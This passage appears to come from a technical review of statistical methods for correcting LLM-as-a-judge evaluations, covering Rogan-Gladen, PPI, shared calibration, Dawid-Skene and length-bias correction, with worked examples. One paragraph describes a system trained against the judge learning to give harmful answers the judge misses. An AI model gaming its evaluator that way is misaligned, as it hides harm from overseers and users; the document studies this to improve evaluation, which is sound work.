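The method extends to scores with more than two values. The evaluator estimates how often the judge gives each score for each expert grade, then finds the mix of expert grades that would produce the observed mix of scores. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers on a six-point scale from strong reject to strong accept, with a judge that avoided the extremes. On average the judge rated about 312 papers "weak accept", against a true count of 250, and the correction reduced this to about 265. The corrected counts were also several times noisier than the raw ones, because the method estimated 36 rates, one for each pair of expert grade and judge score, from only 200 calibration papers.

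### Why the interval is so wide

Lee and colleagues use a standard approximation for the variance of the corrected estimate. Write f for the flag rate in the pool of N answers, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of harmful and acceptable answers in the calibration set. Then

variance = [f(1 − f)/N + (1 − θ̂)² Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + θ̂² Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / J².

With 20 harmful and 180 acceptable answers, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 5.1% to 17.8%. The clinicians' grades alone gave a standard error of 2.1 points. After this correction, 10,000 judge scores and 200 expert grades together give about the same precision as 86 expert grades alone.

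The specificity accounts for about 77% of the variance and the sensitivity for about 20%, so almost none of this uncertainty comes from the pool. Specificity matters more, even though 180 answers went into estimating it, because it applies to the acceptable answers, which make up nearly 90% of the stream.

Dividing by J then enlarges every error in the numerator. For a given numerator error, halving J doubles the standard error, so the variance grows as 1/J². Judge B, with a J of 0.39, would give a standard error of about 5 points.

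*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimate equals the PPI estimate with the weight λ set to 1/J. In the running example that is 10 + (18 − 17)/0.70, which is again 11.4%. The weight is 1.43, but a weight of 0.44 would minimise the variance, so the Rogan-Gladen estimate has a higher variance than PPI with the best weight.

The weight is so large because the Rogan-Gladen correction does not use the share of answers the clinicians found harmful, which was 20 of 200. It uses the harmful answers only to measure sensitivity and the acceptable ones only to measure specificity. This discards the best direct evidence about θ if the 200 answers are a random sample of the stream, but it may be the right choice if they are not.

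With a very large pool, the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate is the variance of the expert-only estimate multiplied by 1/ρ² − 1, where ρ is the correlation between judge and experts. The correction is therefore more precise than the expert grades alone only if ρ is above about 0.71. At that correlation, PPI with the best weight already halves the variance, as doubling the number of expert grades would. In the running example, where the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the corrected estimate would not be more precise than the clinicians' grades alone at any harm rate. It would only match them if about 43% of the answers were harmful.

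Lee and colleagues derive the corresponding condition for judges whose sensitivity and specificity are equal. Both must be at least about 85%, and at that level the correction only breaks even, and only when the true rate is 50%. At 95%, the correction helps when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. They also tested seven current judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. None met the condition, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of paired answers, GPT-4.1-mini did meet it.

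### What has to stay the same

Despite these numbers, Lee and colleagues defend the correction because calibration data often do not match the data under evaluation. Experts may have graded a fixed set of answers months ago, perhaps one assembled to include many mistakes, while new answers keep arriving with a different harm rate. The correction remains valid in that situation if the judge's verdict depends only on the true grade, so that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

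Chen and colleagues, whose proof about the best use of yes-or-no verdicts appeared in the previous section, assume instead that the calibration set is a random sample of the same stream. Under that assumption, they prove that even original PPI, which uses a weight of 1, has lower variance in large samples than the Rogan-Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. PPI with the best weight has even lower variance.

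Two changes to the running example show that each side is right about its own case. In the first, the true harm rate rises to 20% after the clinicians finish grading, but the judge's error rates stay the same, so the judge now flags 24% of the pool. In the second, the evaluator sends the clinicians 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers, as in the previous section, but forgets to account for selecting them this way.

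| Method | What must be the same in the calibration set and the pool | Harm rate rises to 20% | Clinicians grade 100 flagged and 100 unflagged (true rate 10.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | The harm rate | 10% | 24.7% |
| Original PPI | The judge's average error | 17% | −7% |
| Harm rate by verdict (nearly the same as PPI with the best weight) | The harm rate among flagged answers and among unflagged answers | 13.1% | 10.4% |
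| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 20% | −29% |

The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true harm rate in the first case but gives a badly wrong estimate in the second. Choosing answers by the judge's verdict distorts the apparent error rates, raising sensitivity among the graded answers to 0.95 and lowering specificity to 0.65. Which rates carry over from one set to the other therefore depends on how the sets came to differ. Sensitivity and specificity carry over if the sets differ only in how many answers are harmful, while the harm rates among flagged and unflagged answers carry over if the evaluator selected by verdict.

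Lee and colleagues tested their claim in a simulation with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7. They held the true rate in the test data at 50% and varied it in the calibration data from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. This confirms the algebra, but the simulation kept the judge's error rates constant, so it can't show how often they stay constant in practice. There is good reason to doubt that they do. A harmful answer may recommend a fatal overdose or leave out a minor warning, and a judge will probably catch the first more often. If minor omissions make up more of the harmful answers, sensitivity falls even though the judge hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues list length, style and type of prompt as factors that could break the assumption.

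Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, and the estimators used only a random 10% of them. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI with a tuned weight were on average 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate close to 90% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which is most of the range from 0 to 100%.

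These judges were weak, with estimated values of J between 0.14 and 0.46, and 40 to 50 votes are very few for estimating two error rates. In Lee and colleagues' own Arena experiment, with older models and GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, with coverage of 95 to 99%. The correction can give usable intervals, but an evaluator who can draw the calibration set at random from the stream has no reason to prefer it. Chen and colleagues leave to future work the case where the two sets differ.

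### One calibration set for several systems

The strongest practical argument for the Rogan-Gladen correction is that it could save expert time. If a judge has the same error rates on every system, experts need to measure those rates only once. Each further system then needs only judge scores, whereas PPI needs new expert grades for each one.

When two systems share the same error rates, the specificity cancels from the comparison, and the estimated difference is

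θ̂_A − θ̂_B = (flag rate of A − flag rate of B) / J.

Fiedler examined what happens when the judge's error rates differ between systems. He proposes two diagnostics, J for each system and ΔJ, the difference between the two J values. In his simulations, the true difference between two systems was 5 points, and the judge's sensitivity equalled its specificity. When J was 0.3 for the first system, the shared correction became steadily more biased as ΔJ increased. By the time ΔJ reached 0.3, the correction had a larger bias and lower coverage than the judge's uncorrected scores. PPI++, which used separate grades for each system, kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

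He then turned to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key replaces the expert grades, so the true accuracy of both models is known. Sensitivity here is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

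Fiedler randomly assigned a third of the questions in each subject to calibration and the rest to testing. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a new one with no budget for labels. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections for each model used twice as many labels in total. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as judge.

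| Subject | J for Gemma / Qwen | True difference | Judge alone | Rogan-Gladen, shared | Rogan-Gladen, separate | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 / 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

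Biology is the worst case. Gemma was truly better by 0.048, but the shared correction estimated the difference at −0.330, with a 95% interval from −0.493 to −0.194. An evaluator would have confidently concluded that the better model was much worse. With the other judge, the estimate was −0.218, and its interval also excluded zero.

The judge's error rates explain most of this. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Fiedler derives the bias that results when an evaluator applies system B's error rates to system A:

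bias = [θ_A × (Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − θ_A) × (Sp_A − Sp_B)] / J_B.

For biology this comes to about −46 points. The shared correction estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24% when it was 77%, an error of 52 points. The gap in sensitivity was 24 points, and dividing by a J of 0.38 roughly doubled its effect. Giving each model its own Rogan-Gladen correction removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference was then too wide to be useful, from −0.635 to +0.528.

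PPI++ also failed in biology. It got the direction right, but its estimate of +0.149 was about three times the true difference, and its interval, from 0.059 to 0.237, excluded the true value. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval to between 0.090 and 0.195 but barely corrected the estimate, which was still +0.142.

Fiedler links this failure to the poor quality of the judge, but a low J should not bias PPI++. It should push the weight λ towards zero, which leaves little more than the average of the graded answers. All of the PPI++ estimates for biology, with both judges and both label budgets, came from the same third of the questions and fell between +0.133 and +0.149. Gemma seems to have done unusually well on that third. If so, the error comes from one unlucky set of labels, though with the larger budget, missing the truth by more than three standard errors would be very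 unlucky. Repeating the experiment with other random splits would show whether this is the explanation, but Fiedler used only one.

### What the diagnostics can miss

In biology, the diagnostics clearly showed a problem. The estimate of ΔJ was −0.289, with an interval well away from zero, and J for Gemma was so low that its interval included zero. In mathematics, the diagnostics showed no problem, since the values of J were moderate and the interval for ΔJ, from −0.253 to 0.016, included zero. Yet the shared correction gave a difference of −8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero, even though the models were practically equal. Fiedler therefore treats a small ΔJ as necessary but not sufficient for a shared correction to be reliable.

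His bias formula shows, more specifically, that the shared correction can be wrong even when J is the same for both systems. Suppose a judge is more lenient towards one system, accepting more of its correct answers and more of its wrong ones. Sensitivity rises and specificity falls, so J may not change. If J is 0.70 and the judge's sensitivity is 5 points higher and its specificity 5 points lower for that system, ΔJ is zero but the shared correction is wrong by about 7 points.

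In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, and its sensitivity was about 5 points higher. The two differences partly cancelled, so the interval for ΔJ included zero, but the shared correction overstated Gemma's lead by almost 20 points. An evaluator should compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J. Fiedler's reporting checklist includes all three.

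The judge's raw scores can also mislead when the difference between them is nearly correct. In law, Mistral Large greatly overstated the accuracy of both models, but the two errors happened to cancel, so its scores gave a difference of +2.5 points when the true difference was +2.6.

Checking any of these quantities requires expert grades for every system, which sharing a calibration was meant to avoid. Fiedler concedes that this cancels part of the saving, but suggests that once an evaluator has shown that a judge is stable across a set of systems, later evaluations can share the calibration. That works for later evaluations of the same systems, but the judge may not be stable on a new one. His evidence comes from two fairly small models and four subjects, so it shows how large the errors can be but not how common they are.

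### New judge versions, new topics and training against the judge

Error rates can also change over time for a single system. In the table below, the true harm rate in the running example stays at 10%, and the evaluator keeps using the old clinician grades and error rates. The PPI column uses the old weight of 0.44.

| Change | New flag rate | Rogan-Gladen | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 10% | 10% |
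| A new judge version has a specificity of 0.85 | 21.5% | 16.4% | 12.0% |
| A fifth of the questions are on a new topic where specificity is 0.70 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 11.6% |
| Training against the judge lowers its sensitivity to 0.40 | 13% | 4.3% | 8.2% |

PPI comes closer in every row because it gives the judge less weight. For the same reason, its estimate would be slow to reflect a real change. When the harm rate doubled in the earlier example, the estimate moved only to 13.1%. The evaluator would see a flag rate of 21.5% if the new judge raised more false alarms, or if the judge had stayed the same and harm had risen to 16.4%, and could not tell from the flag rate which had happened.

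A new judge version is the easiest change to deal with. The evaluator can measure the new judge's error rates by running it on answers that clinicians have already graded, with no new expert work. The same procedure can reveal unannounced updates to a judge that a company provides over the internet. If the judge's verdicts on the same answers differ from its earlier ones by more than the usual variation between runs, the judge must have changed.

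New topics require new expert grades, because the old calibration set contains no evidence about them. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups of outputs, such as short and long answers, correcting each group separately, and weighting the results by each group's share of the stream. In the table, a separate correction for the new topic would restore the estimate to 10%. But each group then needs enough harmful and enough acceptable answers of its own.

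Training a system against the judge is more dangerous, because the error makes the system look safer. If developers reward an assistant for answers that the judge does not flag, it can learn to give fewer harmful answers or to give harmful answers that the judge misses. In the last row of the table, only the second has happened. The harm rate is still 10%, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate has fallen by more than half. Choosing the best of many versions by the judge's scores can have a similar but milder effect, since part of the winner's lead may come from the judge's mistakes.

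Rerunning the judge on old answers would not expose this problem, because only the answers have changed. The evaluator needs clinicians' grades for the new system's answers. In a random sample of 200, clinicians would find about 20 harmful answers, and the judge would have flagged about 8 of them, compared with 16 before. PPI can use these grades to correct the estimate without assuming that the old error rates still hold.

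### Putting limits on the error rates

Knowing something about the judge's error rates can greatly reduce the standard error. If the sensitivity and specificity in the running example were known exactly, combining the judge's scores with the clinicians' grades would give a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with 1.8 for PPI with the best weight. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty in PPI comes from having to learn how the judge errs.

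Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to capture some of this gain with *constrained maximum likelihood*. Maximum likelihood finds the harm rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) that together make the observed counts most probable. The counts are the four cells of the calibration table and the numbers of flagged and unflagged answers in the pool. Chen and colleagues show that, without constraints, this method is as precise in large samples as PPI with the best weight. Shen and colleagues set limits on the judge's two error rates and find the best solution within them.

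They set the limits to 75% credible intervals, computed from the calibration set with flat priors. In the running example, these would be about 67 to 87% for sensitivity and about 8 to 13% for the false-alarm rate. The unconstrained solution lies inside both ranges, so the limits would not change the estimate here. They matter when grades are scarce and the unconstrained solution has error rates that are unlikely given the graded answers.

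The gains were modest in the experiments. On a collection of toxic comments and a set of safety-related answers, the mean squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with methods that did not divide the outputs into groups, roughly the same effect as having 10% more expert grades. A second version groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and sets separate limits for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on the toxic comments and 30% on the safety-related answers, with the largest gains where there were few expert grades.

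The risk is that the limits are wrong. Shen and colleagues prove that fixing the error rates at wrong values biases the estimate however much data the evaluator collects. When harm is rare, a wrong false-alarm rate causes the most bias. In the running example, assuming a false-alarm rate of 12% when it was really 10% would make the estimate about 2.4 points too low, which is more than the standard error of PPI. Limits that come from the data are safer than fixed values because they widen when there are few grades. However, the theory covers only fixed values, so only the experiments support the data-based limits.

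A Bayesian model replaces hard limits with a prior on each error rate, which makes some values less plausible without ruling them out. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model, which builds on work by von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues from 2022 and 2024. The model treats the judge's verdicts as noisy observations of the true grades and estimates the error rates together with the target quantity, so the posterior reflects uncertainty about the judge.

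Von Däniken and colleagues applied it to systems that search a collection of documents and answer from what they find. They counted a system as good if it answered correctly when the search succeeded and declined to answer when the search failed. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave separate verdicts on the search and on the answer. The researchers let both verdicts depend on everything that had happened, including whether the system had declined to answer, which added 18 parameters to the model. They did this because preliminary analyses did not support the simplest model, which applies Lee and colleagues' assumption twice by letting each verdict depend only on its own true grade.

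One experiment measured how much the judge added to 200 cases with human labels, for a system built on the model Apertus 8B.

| Judge-labelled cases added | Width of 95% interval, good behaviour | Average error | Width of 95% interval, correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 points | 1.7 points | 12.5 points | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 8.4 points | 1.7 points | 11.8 points | 2.4 points |
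| 5,000 | 8.0 points | 1.7 points | 11.5 points | 2.3 points |

Even 5,000 extra cases narrowed the intervals by only 15% for good behaviour and 8% for correct answers, and the average error barely changed. The judge accepted 88% of the correct answers but also 43% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.45. With about 30% of the answers correct, the correlation between judge and human labels is roughly 0.42. At that correlation, the formula for PPI with the best weight predicts that the interval for correct answers would narrow by about 9%, so the Bayesian model's 8% was close to the theoretical limit.

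This experiment used flat priors, which add no outside knowledge. A prior based on earlier studies of the same judge could narrow the intervals further. It would also reintroduce a weaker form of the assumption behind shared calibration, because those studies measured the judge's errors on other systems. The right weight for such a prior depends on how much error rates usually vary between systems, which an evaluator can estimate only by grading several of them.

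## Several fallible graders at once

Experts contradict each other, as METR's maintainers and the business experts in EuroExec did, but every method so far has treated the clinicians' grades as correct. An evaluator can instead assume that experts, crowd workers and automated judges all make errors when judging a *latent grade*, a true grade or consensus that nobody observes directly. A statistical model then estimates the latent grades and each grader's error rates together.

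### What the latent grade stands for

Some disagreements are about facts. If two clinicians disagree about whether a dose is dangerous, further investigation may show that one of them is wrong. In such cases, the latent grade is the right answer, and a grade that differs from it is an error.

Other disagreements are about values. Two clinicians may agree on every fact about an answer that told a worried parent to wait until morning, but disagree on how to weigh the risk of false reassurance against the burden of a needless hospital visit. There is then no hidden fact to recover. A model that assumes a latent grade will still estimate one, usually close to the majority's view, and will assign a high error rate to graders in the minority.

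One way around this is to define the target by the panel's votes. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital where the most common verdict among five radiologists counts as the truth, but the five cannot all read every X-ray. The paper's model predicts the missing votes from a classifier's output and the votes already cast. The target could also be a different function of the votes, such as whether at least one radiologist sees a rare, deadly disease. Such a target can be checked by collecting all five votes, though it depends on who is on the panel.

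Another way is to model the disagreement. In *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), each pair of answers has its own probabilities that a rater will prefer the first, prefer the second or call a tie. A 60–40 split can then be a property of the pair, without 40% of the raters being wrong. Each rater also has error rates. Real disagreement and careless grading can look much the same in the data, so to separate them, Zhang and colleagues have to assume that a rater's error rates are the same for every pair and that raters usually report the verdict they have reached.

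### What noise in the expert grades does

The *reliability* of a single expert's grades is the share of their variance that comes from differences in the latent grade. The rest is noise. If the reliability is 0.6 and experts err independently, two experts' grades correlate at 0.6. A proxy that reproduced the latent grade perfectly would correlate with either expert at only √0.6, or about 0.77. More generally,

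correlation with one expert = correlation with the latent grade × √reliability.

This explains how a judge can agree with experts more closely than they agree with each other. In EuroExec, two experts' rankings correlated at roughly 0.38, while the judge's rankings correlated with one expert's at roughly 0.49. Dividing 0.49 by √0.38 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.8 between the judge and the experts' consensus, if the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts'.

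Noise in the expert's grades also limits what PPI can gain, because the method treats every disagreement with the expert as the judge's error. If an expert's grades have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect judge correlates with them at only 0.77, and each expert grade is then worth at most 2.5 grades used without the judge. Averaging several experts' grades raises that limit. If one grade has reliability r, the average of k grades has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), so two experts with a reliability of 0.6 reach 0.75 and three reach 0.82.

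Random errors in numerical scores can cancel out and leave the average unbiased, but errors in yes-or-no grades usually don't. Clinicians can only undercount harm when grading harmful answers and overcount it when grading acceptable ones, and most answers are acceptable. Suppose the clinicians in the running example miss 10% of the harmful answers and call 5% of the acceptable ones harmful. By the Rogan-Gladen formula, the 10% they reported corresponds to a true harm rate of (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 5.9%. The clinicians' average and the PPI estimate would both settle near 10%, however many answers the clinicians graded.

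The judge would also look worse than it is. Only 53% of the answers these clinicians called harmful would truly be harmful, so a flawless judge would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.53.

### The Dawid-Skene model

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate several graders' error rates without knowing the right answers. In their model, each output has a latent grade, which is "harmful" with probability θ. Each grader has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the grader gives each grade for each latent grade. With two possible grades, the grader's sensitivity and specificity determine the whole table. The model assumes that graders err independently given the latent grade.

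That assumption allows the probabilities to be multiplied. If grader j gives an output the grade yⱼ, the probability of all its grades together is

θ × ∏ P(yⱼ | harmful) + (1 − θ) × ∏ P(yⱼ | acceptable),

where ∏ means the product over all graders. Multiplying this expression over all outputs gives the likelihood, and the analyst looks for the harm rate and confusion matrices that make it largest.

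The two terms also give the probability that a particular output is harmful. This example uses the clinicians' error rates from above, a harm rate of 5.9%, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Suppose one clinician calls an answer harmful and another calls it acceptable. If the judge flags the answer, the first term is 0.0042 and the second is 0.0045, so the probability of harm is about 49%. If the judge doesn't flag it, the probability falls below 3%.

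Dawid and Skene fitted the model iteratively. The analyst starts with a rough guess at the latent grades, such as the majority vote, and calculates each grader's error rates against it. The analyst then uses these error rates to calculate new probabilities for the latent grades, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. A Bayesian version puts priors on the unknowns and draws samples from their posterior.

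With yes-or-no grades, the method generally needs at least three graders. Three graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and because the frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, seven are independent, matching the model's seven unknowns: the harm rate and two error rates per grader. Two graders give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Even three graders leave a second, mirror-image solution in which "harmful" and "acceptable" are swapped and every grader is usually wrong. The analyst rules it out by assuming that graders do better than chance.

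If the analyst accepts an expert's grade for an answer as correct, only one of the two terms in the formula applies to that answer. The answer then provides direct evidence about the other graders' errors and shows which latent class is "harmful". With one judge and exact clinician grades, the model reduces to the maximum likelihood method of the previous section. If the clinicians are fallible too, each needs a confusion matrix, and one clinician and one judge per answer are too few to show which of them is making the errors. The analyst must then either collect more expert grades on some answers or rely on a prior.

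*Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a Bayesian version of the model estimates the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which people prefer one system's output to another's. On the first three datasets in the table, the judges were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, each with three different prompts. The other three datasets had stronger judges, such as GPT-4, but the two systems being compared were artificial, made by randomly assigning 80% of the preferred outputs to one and 20% to the other. The table gives the average error of the estimated win rate in percentage points.

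| Dataset | Judges' raw win rate | Dawid-Skene, no human grades | Dawid-Skene, prior from human grades of other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 16.7 | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| OpenMEVA (stories) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| HANNA (stories) | 7.9 | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| LLMBar (instructions) | 14.2 | 14.0 | not tested |
| LLMEval² (instructions) | 17.8 | 15.7 | not tested |
| MT-Bench (instructions) | 16.2 | 19.0 | not tested |

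Without human grades, the model was clearly more accurate than the raw judges on two datasets and less accurate on two. Adding human grades of other systems improved its accuracy on all three datasets where Gao and colleagues could use them, though on HANNA it was still slightly less accurate than the raw judges. They also tested a simpler method, which draws each judge's error rates from their posteriors, applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to each draw and pools the results across judges. With grades from other systems, this method's errors were 11.2 points on SummEval, 6.4 on OpenMEVA and 12.9 on HANNA.

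When people graded some of the actual comparisons, both methods improved, and grading about 30% of them was usually enough to beat the raw judges. Beating the raw judges is a weak standard because, if those 30% are a random sample, the human grades alone give an unbiased estimate. The experiment does not show that the judges added anything to that estimate.

### Difficult outputs and severe graders

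Dawid-Skene assumes that a grader has the same error rates on every output. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, one version of the Gemini judge agreed with people on 80% of the pairs where people preferred one system, but on only 43% of the pairs where they preferred the other. They argue that when one system is much better, a judge easily recognises its wins but often misses the weaker system's occasional wins. If so, a judge's error rates depend on which outputs it sees.

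GLAD, a model that Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, adds the difficulty of each output. The probability of a correct grade is 1/(1 + e^(−ability × ease)), where ability is the grader's and ease is the output's. On a very hard output the ease is near zero, so even able graders are right only about half the time, and disagreement there lowers the estimate of a good grader's ability only slightly. MACE, from 2013, instead estimates how often each grader guesses.

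Graders using a rating scale may differ in severity. Two clinicians may rank every answer in the same order while one gives mostly 4s and the other mostly 3s. Models from educational testing account for this difference by subtracting each grader's severity from the quality of the work on a common scale. To separate severe graders from poor answers, the evaluator has to give different graders some of the same answers, or allocate the answers at random.

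*Bridge*, a model that Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, applies the idea to judges. It gives each answer a latent human score, Z. People turn Z into a rating through a series of cutoffs, with some randomness, so a score between two cutoffs most often produces the rating between them. The judge has its own cutoffs, which capture its severity, and its own score:

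judge's score = β × Z + γ × X,

where X contains measurable features of the answer, such as its length, and γ shows how much each feature moves the judge relative to people. To fit the model, Maia Polo and colleagues work out the judge's score from the probabilities it assigns to each rating, then estimate β, γ and the human cutoffs from a set of human ratings.

Tests of Bridge used six judges on BigGen Bench, where people rated answers on a five-point scale, and on 5,000 user votes from Chatbot Arena. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features, Bridge predicted human ratings better than the judges' raw probabilities did. It also clearly outperformed ordinary logistic regression on those probabilities on BigGen Bench, and did at least as well on Chatbot Arena.

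With the features included, all six judges gave longer answers lower scores than people did, on both datasets. This contradicts the common view that judges favour length, but it may be an artefact of the model. The formula for the judge's score has no error term, so it cannot account for a judge that misreads an answer for reasons outside X. If people tend to prefer longer answers and the judge is simply a noisy measure of their preferences, length helps to predict the human ratings even after accounting for the judge's score. The model then treats this as a judge bias against length. The largest effect on Chatbot Arena was for GPT-4.1-nano (−2.05) and the smallest for the stronger GPT-4.1 (−0.54), as expected under this explanation. Noise does not so easily explain why all six judges favoured bold text more than Arena users did.

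### When graders share their mistakes

Dawid-Skene multiplies the graders' probabilities because it assumes that their errors are independent. Judges built from similar models and similar training data may well make the same mistakes. If k judges are equally accurate and every pair of them has errors that correlate at r, their average is as precise as that of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 9/5, or 1.8. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the figure above 2.

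A model that ignores the correlation will be overconfident. Suppose that the clinicians' grades are exact again and the evaluator runs three identical copies of the running example's judge. When one copy flags an answer, the probability of harm rises from 10% to 47%, as in the calibration set. The other two copies add no information. But if Dawid-Skene treats all three flags as independent, with the same error rates for each copy, the probability rises to 98%.

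The calibration set can be used to test whether the judges err independently. If they do, two judges that each raise false alarms on 10% of acceptable answers should share about 2 false alarms among the 180 acceptable answers. If they share 10, their errors correlate at about 0.5. Clinicians' errors can distort this test, because when a clinician is wrong, all the judges that are right seem to have made the same mistake. A second expert's opinion on the answers where several judges contradict the clinician would help distinguish the judges' shared errors from the clinician's.

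Shared errors are more dangerous when there are no expert grades, because the model then infers accuracy from agreement. If most of the judges favor long answers, the latent grade that best fits their verdicts will partly measure length. The model will rate those judges as accurate and a grader who ignores length as unreliable.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared aggregation methods on 12 datasets, using 11 to 20 small language models as judges. On two sets of preferences about helpfulness and safety, Dawid-Skene agreed with the reference labels only 55% of the time, while a majority vote agreed 70% of the time. On a set of toxic comments, Dawid-Skene did better, with 74% agreement against 69% for the majority vote. The paper did not isolate the cause, but errors shared among the judges could produce Dawid-Skene's poor results.

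Their own method, CARE, assumes that several hidden factors influence all the judges. One is quality, and the others are *confounders* such as length or style. The version for numerical scores starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. An entry in this inverse is zero when two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known. CARE splits the inverse into a part with few non-zero entries, for direct links between particular judges, and a part with a simple overall pattern, for the hidden factors. A second version, for yes-or-no grades and preferences, looks for three groups of judges that are independent given the hidden factors, much as Dawid-Skene needs three graders.

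CARE then identifies one factor as quality, by default the one that produces the most shared variation among the judges. This works if quality affects the judges' scores more than any other shared influence does. If length affects them more, CARE will treat length as quality. As a safeguard, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human-rated outputs.

CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores, beating the best alternative by 3% to 25%. The paper's headline error reduction of 26.8% is relative to majority voting on one dataset, where the reduction relative to the best alternative was about 8%. On five of the other six datasets, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method, but it was not always the same version. For preferences between Reddit replies, one version was 70% accurate and the other 54%, compared with 63% for majority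 voting. An evaluator without expert grades would have had no direct way to tell which version was more accurate.

### Which biases the judges' verdicts can reveal

The difficulty of telling length from quality has a mathematical explanation, which Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. They consider a judge that compares answers in pairs. A common model for such comparisons, the *Bradley-Terry model*, gives each answer a quality and uses the difference to predict the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), that the judge prefers the first answer. With a length effect and a position effect added, it becomes

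log-odds = (quality of first − quality of second) + c × (length of first − length of second) + κ.

Here c measures how much the judge favors length, and κ measures how much it favors whichever answer comes first. Adding 0.5 × length to the quality of every answer and subtracting 0.5 from c leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish a judge that favors length from one that correctly recognizes longer answers as better.

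Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts from four judges. When they changed c and refitted the qualities, the model explained the data equally well, even in the largest sets, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. Bayesian software will still report a value for c, but that value comes from the prior. Using the usual priors amounts to assuming that quality and length are uncorrelated, so the model removes whatever part of the judge's preference correlates with length.

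Removing the effect of length on scores can do harm. In SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human scores, people gave longer summaries higher scores. Removing this effect lowered the share of the best summaries that the method found from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each question, the share of best answers found fell from 0.58 to 0.52. GPT-4 had ranked detailed answers higher, so the reference ranking contained the supposed bias.

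The same correction helped weaker judges when length was irrelevant to quality. Xu and colleagues built answers from true and false statements and padded some of them with empty but authoritative-sounding clauses. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge, counting wins found 50% of the five best answers, and the corrected model found 82%. Most of the stronger judges found all five without correction, though some of these results rest on only one or two sets of answers. In simulations, the correction began to hurt once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setting.

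The evaluator therefore needs other evidence, such as a few trusted comparisons, to decide whether to remove a length effect. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with these comparisons at least as well as the raw ranking does. In 6,000 trials on 60 sets of answers, this rule never applied a harmful correction when it had ten or more trusted comparisons. However, it applied a helpful correction only 34% of the time with ten comparisons and 59% of the time with 40.

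The evaluator can instead show the judge a short and a long version of the same content. The two have the same quality by design, so the judge's preference between them measures c directly. This needs no expert grades, but it works only if the extra words add nothing that experts would value. If the longer version of a medical answer also explains the risks more clearly, the two versions differ in quality, and the evaluator needs clinicians' grades again.

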